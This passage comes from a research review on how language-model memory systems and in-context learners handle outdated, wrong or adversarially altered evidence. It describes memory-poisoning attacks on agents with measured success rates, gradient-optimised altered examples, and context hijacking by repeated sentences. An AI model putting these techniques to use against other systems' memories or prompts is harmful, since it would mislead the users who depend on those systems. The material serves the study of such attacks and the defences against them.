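Even perfect matching of names and facts would miss the broken leg, because the injury and the commute are different facts. Chao and colleagues built 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier memory. A language model wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers placed the two remarks in separate conversations within a history of up to 150,000 tokens, most of it unrelated.

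Half the scenarios contain a co-referential conflict, in which both remarks concern the same attribute of the user. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. The other half contain a propagated conflict, in which a change to one attribute affects another, the way the broken leg affects the commute.

Three probes test each scenario:

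- State resolution asks directly about the old fact, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- Premise resistance assumes that the old fact is true, for example by requesting a maintenance plan because the user cycles every day.
- Implicit policy adaptation asks for help that depends on the new situation but mentions neither remark, such as a commute plan for the week.

A language model judged whether each response took the change into account, and its judgments matched human ones 95.8% of the time. The percentages below are scores for co-referential conflicts first, then propagated conflicts. CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues designed themselves, and LightMem both used GPT-4o mini to answer.

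| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
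| CUPMEM | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the existing systems, at 55.2%. It recognised 92% of the co-referential changes when asked about them, but corrected only 30% of the questions that assumed the old fact. Retrieval can't explain this gap, because the model had both remarks in its context for every question. (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both date from early 2026, so newer models may do better.)

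Some of the low scores for premise resistance may be too harsh. A bike still needs maintenance while its owner's leg heals, so an assistant could write a useful maintenance plan without mentioning it. But harsh scoring can't explain most of the failures if the other questions depend more on the outdated fact.

The evidence for a change can also be ambiguous. In one scenario, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The assistant is meant to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling, so it would be sensible for the assistant to ask.

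All 400 scenarios contain a conflict, so the scores don't measure how often a system rejects memories that are still true. An assistant that doubted everything it had stored could do well on the first two probes.

### Overwriting and marking as invalid

Overwriting an outdated memory is the simplest repair, but it can erase information needed to answer later questions about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a system in which a language model rewrote outdated memories in place. It answered every question about the current state correctly but only 42% of those about earlier states. Simple similarity search over the unaltered memories answered all the questions about earlier states correctly.

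Marking a memory as invalid avoids this loss, as long as the search uses the mark. *StaleBench* tested Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a graph and marks a fact as invalid when a new one contradicts it. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 superseded facts, but its default search ignored the marks and returned the current version first for only 34.7% of questions. When the search put valid facts first, that share rose to 83.3%, and answer accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

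Other systems failed in different ways. Version 2.0.11 of Mem0 no longer ran the step that decides whether a new memory should update an old one. ERASE, a published method that the benchmark's author reimplemented, asks a language model to keep, rewrite or delete the stored facts closest to each new one. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, 98.0% of answers were correct. When Qwen2.5-14B made them, it also deleted facts about people and organisations not mentioned in the new statement, and for 13.3% of questions the results contained no version of the fact. These tests used only 150 facts and one answering model, but they show that a repair described in a system's documentation may not work in the installed version.

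### Trustworthy dates or orderly arrival

Every repair that favors the newest version of a memory needs a way to identify it. Reranking uses dates, and simple overwriting uses the order in which memories arrive. *StaleBench* scrambled the dates and the arrival order one at a time. The figures are the percentages of questions for which the current version came first.

| Repair | Both intact | Dates scrambled | Arrival order scrambled |
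|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking by date | 92.5 | 48.4 | 92.5 |
| Overwriting with the latest arrival | 97.2 | 97.2 | 47.2 |
| Overwriting only if the new date is later | 97.2 | 48.8 | 97.2 |

When a repair's source of information fails, the repair does about as badly as plain similarity search, which scored 46.4%. Scrambling everything is an extreme test, but information often arrives out of order when an agent imports old files. In one case from *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), a memory system first receives a company's March 2025 decision to use the computing platform ECS Fargate, then a January document comparing that platform with two others. A system that treated the latest arrival as current would replace the decision with the earlier, undecided comparison. The correct update keeps the decision and adds the reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

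Showing years in the prompt worked well in *StaleBench*, but an agent that relies on Mem0's output can't use this remedy, because neither version of Mem0 tested there returns the dates between which a memory was valid.

### A fixed rule for the newest value

In *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) have a program, rather than the language model, choose between versions of a fact. They use FactConsolidation, where the statements are numbered, so a program can compare them without error. A language model might overlook the numbers or favour the value it knows from training, as in Poikarayil and colleagues' substitution test. Reddy and Challaram cite single-hop scores on this task of 54% for the memory system HippoRAG-v2, 18% for Mem0 and 7% for Graphiti. Poikarayil and colleagues pointed out that Reddy and Challaram's own gain may not come from the program's rule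 alone.

*MoM* provides evidence that ordering information matters. Without it, accuracy on single-hop questions using a store of separate facts was 71–86%, depending on the length of the list. Adding tags that showed the order of arrival raised accuracy to 90–94%, with a language model still choosing which fact to use. A fixed rule may therefore add little if the model can already see a clear order.

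The same tagged store scored only 8–14% on questions that combine several facts. *MoM* attributes this to compounding errors, since the model has to find the current version of a fact at every step, and recommends settling each fact once when storing it. But compounding can't explain the whole decline, since a model that chose correctly 90% of the time at each of four steps would get all four right about 66% of the time. The search may also miss facts about people or places that the question doesn't name, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that some of the official answers don't follow from the newest statements.

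A rule that picks the newest value must also specify which values can replace one another. *TEM* (2026) groups records that have the same subject and the same relation, such as a person and their employer, and keeps older values as history. This assumes that each relation has only one value at a time and that updates arrive in the order of the conversations. The first assumption fails when someone takes a second job without leaving the first. The newest value may also be wrong. *MemTxn* (2026) states that its own rule orders values by time without establishing which are true.

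Some conflicts have no single correct value. A user may want spicy food when eating out and mild food at home, and keeping only the later remark would discard half of that preference. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests 541 cases of irreducible conflict, in which behaviour, preferences or sources disagree. It finds that rules based on recency, majority or source priority discard the relations that make up the conflict. A detector that looked for opposing words found only 18% of these cases.

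Tests of such rules can go wrong if the wording of an old statement reveals that it is outdated. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), the old and current statements are identical except for the value, so only their order shows which is current. An earlier version of the test marked old statements with words such as "deprecated", and the accuracy of ordinary retrieval fell by up to 14 points when the researchers removed a marker of this kind. They also found that a system should give the model the original sentence for each surviving fact, because a shortened record of subject, relation and value made its answers worse.

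### Revising old memories when new evidence arrives

CUPMEM handles unstated changes by checking old memories as soon as new evidence arrives. It sorts memories into fixed slots for different aspects of the user's life. When a new conversation suggests a change, the system searches the matching slot and others that the change might affect. A language model then decides whether to keep each old memory active, mark it as history, replace it with a new value or mark the slot as unknown. The last option fits the broken leg example, where the injury rules out cycling but doesn't show how the user will get to work. When a later question assumes an outdated fact, CUPMEM blocks the assumption and answers from the active memories.

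With GPT-4o mini as the answering model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and questions with false premises. On questions that required applying the new situation to a plan, it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55% without a memory system. CUPMEM needs a scheme that covers the relevant parts of a user's life and a model that can predict which memories a change affects. Chao and colleagues fixed the scheme before the evaluation, but they designed both the system and the benchmark, so the result still needs to be tested on scenarios written by others.

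PACMI instead follows recorded dependencies between memories. For example, an agent might record that a hotel has rooms, conclude from this that the hotel suits a trip, and so decide to book it. If the agent then learns that the hotel is sold out, PACMI marks the record as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the decision as historical. Memories with no link to the hotel record stay active, even if their wording is similar. PACMI keeps the original text, so the agent can still answer questions about what it used to believe.

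Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six earlier memories, one update and three questions: one about the present, one with a false premise and one about the past. The same language model both answered the questions and judged the answers. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative. The entire gap came from the false-premise questions, whose premises a separate component of PACMI checks before answering. Without that component, errors on those 100 questions rose from 3 to 50.

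Removing the cascade itself had a much smaller effect, increasing total errors from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). The answering model had the new evidence in its context for 98.7% of questions, so it could often work out the consequences without the marks. The cascade might be more useful with a larger memory or a longer chain of dependencies, but this experiment didn't test either. The experiment also gave PACMI the correct links between memories. A real agent would have to infer those links from text, and a missing link would leave an outdated conclusion active.

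### Deliberately falsified memories

An attacker can exploit the same steps by interfering with what an agent stores. A poisoned memory can affect many later conversations. *MEMFORM* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five ways to poison an agent's memory and tests six language models on each. The percentages below are the lowest and highest success rates among the models on multiple-choice questions.

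| Type of poisoning | What changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The stored memory itself | 20–91% |
| Evidence | Fabricated experiences replace some of the real ones | 19–79% |
| Scope | Real experiences make a lesson appear to apply more widely than it should | 47–71% |
| Selection | The agent keeps a misleading subset of real experiences | 52–84% |
| Path | The agent processes the same real experiences in a different order | 37–95% |

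These rates cover only questions for which the agent behaved as intended both with no memory and with clean memory. Each success is therefore a harmful flip, in which the poisoned memory made the agent do worse than it did with no memory. The average success rate over the five types ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 84% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and was somewhat higher for every model when it answered in its own words. The eligible questions differed between models, so the figures are not a strict ranking.

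Scope, selection and path poisoning don't require any false records, so checking each memory for accuracy wouldn't detect them. Under scope poisoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved as intended on 99.4% of questions within the setting where the experiences were valid, but on only 26.7% outside it. Selection poisoning depended on what the agent had forgotten. When the same model could learn from all the available experiences instead of the misleading subset, its rate of intended behaviour rose from 28.8% to 96.2%.

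The results for path poisoning also show that the order of an agent's experiences can change its behaviour without an attacker. The questions were chosen so that DeepSeek-V4-Flash always behaved as intended when the experiences arrived in the clean order. It did so on only 77.5% of them when the order was random, and on 42.1% when the order was harmful. The size of this effect depends on how the agent updates its memory, and Pan and colleagues tested only two implementations of a single design.

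Defences helped unevenly. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a keyword filter had no effect on the average attack success rate of 58.8%. The best of the five defences, A-MemGuard, lowered it to 50.6%, mainly by reducing the success rate of path poisoning from 56.8% to 21.4%. Success rates for evidence, scope and selection poisoning all stayed above 60%. The benchmark doesn't estimate how hard the attacks would be to carry out in practice, and content poisoning assumes that the attacker can control what enters the memory store.

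Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton (2026), in *Weighted Memory Tree*, give each memory a score that determines whether it stays in use. Successful actions receive higher scores than failed ones, and a memory's score falls when the agent considers it for the context but doesn't select it. They report that this reduced both the retrieval of poisoned memories and the success of attacks, compared with keeping the full history. But the scores measure usefulness, and age alone doesn't lower them, so a false or outdated memory that the agent keeps selecting can keep its score until a failure or some other event exposes it.

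## Wrong and adversarially altered examples in the prompt

In few-shot classification, the prompt contains a few worked examples, each an input with its label, such as a film review marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new input for the model to label. Changing a single word can make an example wrong. The examples in this section are either wrong from the start or correct but misleading, rather than outdated.

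### Random labels and inverted labels

Experimenters falsify labels in two main ways. They may assign labels at random, in which case the examples contain no rule and the model should still give the true label for the new input. They may also invert every label, for example by marking all favourable reviews "negative". The model is then supposed to learn the inverted rule and call the next favourable review "negative" too.

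A model that ignores the labels in its examples keeps its score on the first test but fails the second. With two possible labels, every answer matches either the true label or the inverted one, so the two scores add up to 100%. A model that gives the true label 90% of the time after inverted examples counts as robust on the first test but as having learned almost nothing on the second. To do well on both, a model has to follow the labels when they form a consistent pattern and rely on its prior when they don't.

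In 2022, Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered accuracy only slightly, according to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025). This suggested that models learn the format of the task from the examples and take the answers mostly from training. In 2023, Wei and colleagues inverted the labels and found that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually learn the inversion, but smaller ones could not. The same year, Halawi and colleagues found attention heads in the late layers that copied a misleading label from the examples, as described in *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026).

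### Can small models learn an inversion?

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using up to eight examples. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as percentages of the answers that contained a recognisable label.

| Task | True label, no examples | True label, 8 correct examples | True label, 8 inverted examples | Inverted label, 8 inverted examples |
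|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |
| Logical relation of sentences (MNLI) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |

On the film reviews, inverted examples reduced the model's accuracy to near chance, but the model did not learn the inversion either. An average near 50% could also come from a mix of prompts on which the model mostly inverted the labels and prompts on which it mostly didn't. On the duplicate questions, even inverted examples raised accuracy above the 40.6% that the model scored with no examples. Krishna Kumar suggests that when the prior is weak, wrong examples can still convey something useful about the task.

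Krishna Kumar concludes that prompting with a few examples cannot override the meaning of a label in models of this size, and cites a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the inverted one, which is impossible, so even a model that had learned the inversion perfectly would score zero.

The accuracies support a weaker conclusion, that eight examples were not enough. On the sentiment tasks, one inverted example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the effect was still growing when the experiment stopped. The instruction to classify the review's sentiment also conflicted with the examples. It never mentioned that the labels had unusual meanings, so a model that kept giving true labels was following the instruction.

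Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared seven models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including transformers, state-space models and hybrids. State-space models such as Mamba carry a running summary through the text instead of looking back at each earlier word. On 16 tasks that involve understanding a passage, they replaced each correct label with a fixed wrong one in both the examples and the answer key. All seven models scored higher with examples than without, and they conclude that all seven can learn new associations from context.

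The two results are compatible because the studies use different baselines. Without examples, Krishna Kumar's model gave the true label for 90.4% of the film reviews, so it would have scored 9.6% against inverted labels. With eight inverted examples in the prompt, it scored 52.6% against inverted labels. Wang and colleagues would count this 43-point gain as learning, while Krishna Kumar counts a score so close to chance as failure.

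Wang and colleagues also varied the share of correct labels from none to all, using up to 32 examples and scoring against the true labels. Unlike Min and colleagues, they found that accuracy on the passage tasks depended heavily on that share. Adding examples made the models worse when at most a quarter of the labels were correct, but helped five of the seven models when three quarters were correct.

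The other two models, Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2, gained little even from fully correct examples but lost a lot from fully wrong ones. They may still be able to learn from correct examples. If they already knew most of the answers, correct examples could improve only the few they would have got wrong, while wrong examples could lead them to change many correct answers.

Models can also behave similarly while using different mechanisms. Wang and colleagues looked for components whose output carries information about the task, and added that output to prompts without examples. On tasks that require recalling facts, such as naming a country's capital, this improved the performance of most models but hardly affected Mamba2. A defence that works by changing these components in a transformer might therefore have no effect in Mamba2.

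### When every example has the same label

Random labels are usually mixed, but Liu studied prompts in which all eight examples had the same label and the correct answer to the new input was the other one. In the main task, the model read a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and labeled it "dog" or "cat". For descriptions of dogs, an answer counted as correct if the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat". The figures below are percentages for these descriptions.

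| Model | Balanced labels | All eight labels "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 56 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86 | 0 |

Qwen3-8B, the largest model tested, started with the highest accuracy and fell to 0%. With seven "cat" labels and one "dog", it was still right 42% of the time. One corrective example just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect. Liu therefore suggests ending a prompt with a correct example that has a different label. A pipeline that retrieves similar examples could create this problem by accident, because similar examples tend to have the same label.

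Answering "cat" after eight "cat" labels may be rational, because the rule "always answer cat" fits every label. Liu notes that a Bayesian learner would treat the labels as strong evidence for that rule. To rule out this explanation, Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". No constant rule fits these labels, yet the models put 42–67% of their probability on the five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers.

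This test is less decisive than it looks, because a reasonable learner would expect a ninth nonsense word after eight questions answered in nonsense words. The low probability of "dog" also doesn't show that the examples suppressed it. In a version of the task with four animals and no examples, three models gave the correct animal at most a 0.2% probability because they spread their probability over many other words. They still ranked it above the other three animals 80–95% of the time.

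The version with four animals better supports the idea of a permitted list. Accuracy was 78–92% with balanced labels, 45–73% with random ones and 0% when all eight labels were the same wrong animal. When "dog" never appeared among the labels, its probability fell to 3.5–41%, compared with 33–82% when the labels were balanced. Random labels can also reduce accuracy considerably, at least in these models.

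Liu then looked at how the wrong answer arises, first by reading off the answer that each layer's internal state favoured in Llama-3.2-1B. In layers 9 to 11, "dog" was ahead almost every time, even when all the labels were "cat". With those labels, it was never ahead by layer 14. With balanced labels, it also lost ground in the last layers but was still ahead 49% of the time. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with correct labels raised the probability of "dog" from 5% to 43%, almost its level with the correct prompt. The information needed for the right answer was therefore present partway through the network, but later layers overrode it. Halawi and colleagues found a similar pattern.

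Liu's main experiments used base models, which have no instruction tuning. Two instruction-tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points when given the same raw text. When the prompts used the normal chat format, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a gap of only 18 points, and the other model's results reversed. It is therefore unclear how much the problem affects ordinary chat assistants.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

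Examples with correct labels can still do harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews to change their sentiment and updated the labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative).

Each prompt contained 32 examples and an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis. As a control, the researchers replaced the reviews with neutral statements, such as "The sun rises in the east", which have no correct sentiment label. The table shows accuracy on unedited reviews, averaged over 100 random selections of examples.

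| Model | No examples | 32 original examples | 32 edited examples | 32 neutral statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Llama-2-7B scored 39.5 points lower with 32 correct examples in the prompt than with none, even though the prompt contained no false statements. Neutral statements did less harm, so the loss did not come merely from disrupting the prompt.

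Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model learns reversal as part of the rule. If it gives weight to "wonderful" but little to "can't say", the example pairs a favourable word with "negative", much as an inverted label would. The model may then apply the same reversal to ordinary reviews. Consistent with this, when there were few edited examples, they did less harm if they looked less like the originals.

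Accuracy fell substantially only when a large share of the examples was edited. With half of them edited, Llama-2-7B still scored 95.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 96.6%. The influence of the edited examples can differ from their share of the total, because a model may not weigh all examples equally. If 8 of 32 examples are edited, they make up 25% of the examples, but their effective share is 50% if the model gives them half of its total weight.

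The position of the edited examples can change how much they affect a model's answers, though not in the same direction for every model. With 24 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B scored 77.6% when the edited ones came last and 81.1% when they came first. Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.1% when they came last and 83.4% when they came first.

The effect was smaller on logic problems, where the altered examples had distracting facts and shuffled premises but kept the original reasoning and answer. On the hardest problems, these alterations lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.8% to 51.9%, just below the 53.0% it scored without examples. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above its 56.5% without examples. Gemma-4-31B scored slightly higher with no examples (87.3%) than with unaltered ones (85.9%), so a strong model may have little to gain from examples.

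### Forcing an answer in linear regression

With language models, researchers have to find harmful examples by trial and error. In linear regression, an attacker can calculate them. The learner receives n examples, each an input vector x_i with a numerical label y_i, and predicts the label of a query x_q. A transformer with a single layer of linear attention, trained on many such problems, can learn to predict

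ŷ = (1/n) Σ y_i x_iᵀ Γ x_q,

where Γ is a matrix fixed during training. This amounts to one step of gradient descent on the examples.

Suppose an attacker adds δ to the first label. Only the first term of the sum changes, so the prediction moves by δ x_1ᵀΓx_q / n. To force a target t, the attacker sets this equal to t − ŷ and solves:

δ = n(t − ŷ) / (x_1ᵀΓx_q).

This works for any target unless the denominator is zero, which for randomly drawn inputs almost never happens.

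As a small example, take the rule y = 2x, with Γ = 1 and five inputs of 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1. The labels are 2, −2, 2, −2 and 2, so every product y_i x_i is 2. For the query x_q = 3, the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6, which is correct. An attacker who wants the answer 0 needs

δ = 5 × (0 − 6) / (1 × 3) = −10,

and changes the first label from 2 to −8. The products are then −8, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Their average is 0, so the prediction is 0 as well. The attacker could instead leave the label at 2 and change the first input from 1 to −4, because only the product of the two matters. With 50 examples of the same kind, the label would have to change by −100, so extra examples raise the size of the change but don't prevent the attack.

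A learner that discards outliers is much harder to move. Suppose it works out a slope y_i/x_i from each example, drops any slope more than 1 away from the median, and averages the rest. After the label attack, the slopes are −8, 2, 2, 2 and 2. It drops the −8 and still predicts 6. By changing one label, the attacker can at most lower one slope to 1 without losing the example, which moves the prediction from 6 to 5.4. Taking control of the median requires altering three of the five examples. (The same learner would also discard the first few examples after a real change in the rule.)

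Discarding outliers is harder in many dimensions, because a single example no longer determines the slope. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* that researchers have made significant progress on efficient methods for robust regression only in the last decade.

Anwar and colleagues prove that an attacker can make the trained linear transformer give any answer by altering one example, and that this holds throughout its training. The attacker can make either the input or the label look typical, but the theorem doesn't guarantee both at once. In their experiments, the inputs have 20 dimensions, each prompt contains 40 examples, and labels typically have a magnitude of about 4.5. If Γ is the identity matrix, moving a prediction by 4.5 requires changing a label by about 40. The linear transformer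 has no check for extreme values, which would catch a change that large.

### Attacks on larger transformers

A standard transformer has several layers and a more complicated form of attention, so no simple formula gives the attack. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on the same regression problems and searched for harmful examples. They started the chosen examples at zero, then repeatedly adjusted them in the direction that brought the prediction closer to the attacker's target. This is an optimised adversary that needs access to the model's weights.

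Altering the input of one example usually brought an eight-layer model's prediction very close to the target. Altering labels alone generally took several examples, whereas one label is enough against the linear transformer.

Adding layers gave no consistent protection. Longer prompts helped if the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but made little difference if the attacker could alter a fixed share of them. Retrieving more documents would therefore help against an attacker who controls one document in a search index, but not against one who controls a tenth of whatever the search returns.

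Anwar and colleagues also tested whether an attack on one model works on another. Attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers, even when the models had started training from different random weights. They transferred poorly between larger models, even though these models shared an architecture and training recipe and did about equally well on clean data. The researchers suggest that the larger models may have learned different methods for solving the same problem, but they did not look inside the models to check.

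Attacks calculated from the formula for the linear transformer failed to push the larger models to the attacker's target, but they still made the predictions much less accurate. Poor transfer therefore protects a model only against an attacker who wants a particular answer. Someone who only wanted the model to be wrong could use these attacks without knowing its weights.

Transfer experiments also test what these transformers compute. Earlier researchers had argued that they carry out ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line. If they do, the transformers and least squares should give similar answers on altered examples. When Anwar and colleagues designed the examples to mislead least squares, some of the transformers gave answers similar to those of least squares. When they designed the examples to mislead a transformer, the answers differed much more. The transformers therefore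 seem to have weaknesses that least squares lacks, even though the two agree on clean data.

### Training on altered examples

Anwar and colleagues then tried adversarial training, using prompts that an attacker has altered. For each training problem, they ran a shortened search of five adjustment steps against the current model, then trained the model to give the correct answer despite the altered examples.

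Models trained with three altered examples also resisted attacks on seven of the 40 examples considerably better than models without this training, especially when the attack changed the inputs. Applying the training only at the end worked about as well as using it from the beginning, and took 100,000 steps instead of 500,000. A developer might therefore be able to make an existing model more resistant without retraining it from scratch.

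Training against altered labels gave only modest protection against altered inputs, and vice versa. Training against altered inputs worked well against attacks that changed both inputs and labels, which is unsurprising because 20 of the 21 numbers in each example belong to the input. Training against altered labels moderately reduced accuracy on clean data, while training against altered inputs reduced it very little.

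These results come from one kind of gradient search and one simple type of problem, so they don't guarantee resistance to a different search. Anwar and colleagues did not work out which method the trained models were using. The models may have learned something like an outlier filter, but this has not been shown.

### Context hijacking and the role of depth

True statements can also mislead a model through repetition. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an example from GPT-2. All versions complete "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis", but they answer "basketball" if enough copies of the sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" come first. The 12-layer version needs two copies, the 24-layer version eight and the 36-layer version eleven. These versions also differ in parameter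 count, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

To study depth separately, Li and colleagues built a mathematical model. Each input is labeled +1 or −1 depending on which side of a boundary it falls on. The boundary varies between tasks but stays near a typical position, which the network learns in training as a prior, much as GPT-2 already associates Nadal with tennis. The attacker takes a query whose correct label is +1, moves a copy of it just across the boundary, where the correct label is −1, and repeats that point N times in the prompt. The examples are correctly labeled, but they are as close to the query as possible while having the opposite label.

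Li and colleagues show that a linear transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent on its examples, starting from its prior. The best step size is roughly proportional to 1/(nL), where n is the number of examples in the training prompts, so a deeper network takes more but smaller steps.

The effect of the repeated example follows from this. Let s be the network's initial score for the point on the boundary, where a positive score means the label +1. Each step moves the score towards −1 and leaves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. With d dimensions, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the fraction left after all L steps is

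q = (1 − Nd/(nL))^L,

and the new score is −1 + (s + 1)q. The query's own score is this plus a small amount for its distance from the boundary, which the repeated example doesn't affect.

Suppose s = 0.5 and the distance from the boundary adds 0.2, so the query starts with a score of 0.7 and the network labels it correctly. The table shows the query's score after the attack, first with enough copies to make Nd/n = 0.5 and then with twice as many.

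| Layers | Score with N copies | Score with 2N copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| 2 | +0.04 | −0.43 |
| 8 | +0.10 | −0.28 |
| No limit | +0.11 | −0.25 |

With N copies, one layer gives the wrong label, while two or more give the right one. Depth helps because many small steps overshoot less than one large step. But most of the benefit comes from the first few layers, and in this example no number of layers can make up for doubling the copies.

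Li and colleagues' general result is an upper bound on the error of c₁ − c₂q, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and q contains an unspecified factor. Since q falls with the number of copies N and grows with the training prompt length n and the network depth L, the bound rises with more copies and falls with longer training prompts and deeper networks. (Their text reverses these directions for q but draws the correct conclusion.) In their experiments with linear transformers, accuracy fell towards 50% as the copies accumulated, but more slowly in deeper networks and in those trained on longer prompts.

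Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth, but their attacker could choose any input or label and tailor it to the model. The attacker in Li and colleagues' analysis can only repeat a single correct example. The two studies also used different tasks and architectures. Greater depth may help against repetition without helping against an attacker who searches for a model's weak points.

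### From toy models to language models

These small models show that a method that learns well from clean examples can still be vulnerable to bad ones. The linear transformer learns accurately but is completely vulnerable to a single altered label. Its training data contained no outliers, so it was never rewarded for detecting them. Small models also allow experiments that are hard to run on a large language model, such as training several copies from scratch to see whether they have the same weaknesses.

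The attack on the linear transformer works because a label can be any number, however large. The size of its effects does not carry over to a sentiment task, where a label is one of two words and an attacker cannot make one "negative" stronger than another. The nearest equivalent is to add more copies of a label or place them better, as in Liu's experiments, where it took eight identical labels to bring Qwen3-8B to 0%. Altering an input can do more harm than altering a label, since a passage can contain almost any text.

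The regression models also lack the prior knowledge that makes label experiments with language models hard to interpret. In Anwar and colleagues' set-up, every rule is as likely as its opposite before any examples are given, so inverting the labels would produce another regression problem. Li and colleagues include a prior, but it consists of one preferred direction. A language model, by contrast, has learned what "positive" and "negative" mean from an enormous amount of text that already contained errors, jokes and contradictions.

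It is also uncertain whether GPT-2's mistake about Nadal involves the mechanism that Li and colleagues analyse. Their theory treats the sentence about basketball as a labelled example close to a boundary, but GPT-2 might just be repeating a word that has appeared many times. Jiang and colleagues, who described context hijacking in 2024, attributed it to associative memory instead of learning from examples. One test would be to repeat a sentence that mentions basketball but has nothing to do with Nadal. If GPT-2's answer changed after a similar number of copies, the error would have little to do with learning from examples.

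## Agents that learn from rewards in context

In most of the tests so far, the experimenters chose all the evidence in the context. An agent that learns from rewards produces much of its own evidence, because it only sees the results of the actions it takes. The simplest example is the bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, without knowing their average payoffs. After each choice it sees a reward from that arm and learns nothing about the others, so it has to divide its choices between trying uncertain arms and using the one that looks best.

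An in-context reinforcement learner gets better at this game as the log of past choices and rewards in its context grows.

### Two ways to train a reward learner

Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a transformer to imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers run the algorithm on many tasks and save the history of each run, from its early mistakes to its later successes. The transformer learns to predict the algorithm's next action from the history up to that point. To do this well, it has to reproduce the way the algorithm improves with experience.

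The decision-pretrained transformer, which Lee and colleagues introduced the same year, learns from correct answers instead. It receives a set of recorded interactions, which can come from random play, and the agent's current situation. It is trained to predict the best action in that situation, supplied by an oracle that knows the task. In use, the model starts with no recorded interactions and adds its own as it acts.

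Neither method trains a model to discount its log unless the training logs contain bad evidence. Run and Ding suggest checking, for each context window in the training data, whether useful context becomes invalid and whether the training signal then favours a change of behaviour. Even a dataset that covers thousands of tasks can fail this check if every window is a consistent record of one unchanging task.

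### How one false reward affects the rest of the log

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.8 and arm B always gives 0.6. An agent tries each arm once, then keeps choosing the one with the higher average. If an attacker changes A's first logged reward to 0, the agent chooses B in every later round and gets no more rewards from A that could correct the error. Over 500 rounds, the false entry reduces its total reward by 498 × 0.2, or about 100 points.

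Occasional exploration limits the damage. After four more true rewards, A's average would be 0.64 and the agent would return to it. But an agent that tries A only once every 20 rounds needs about 80 rounds to collect those four rewards.

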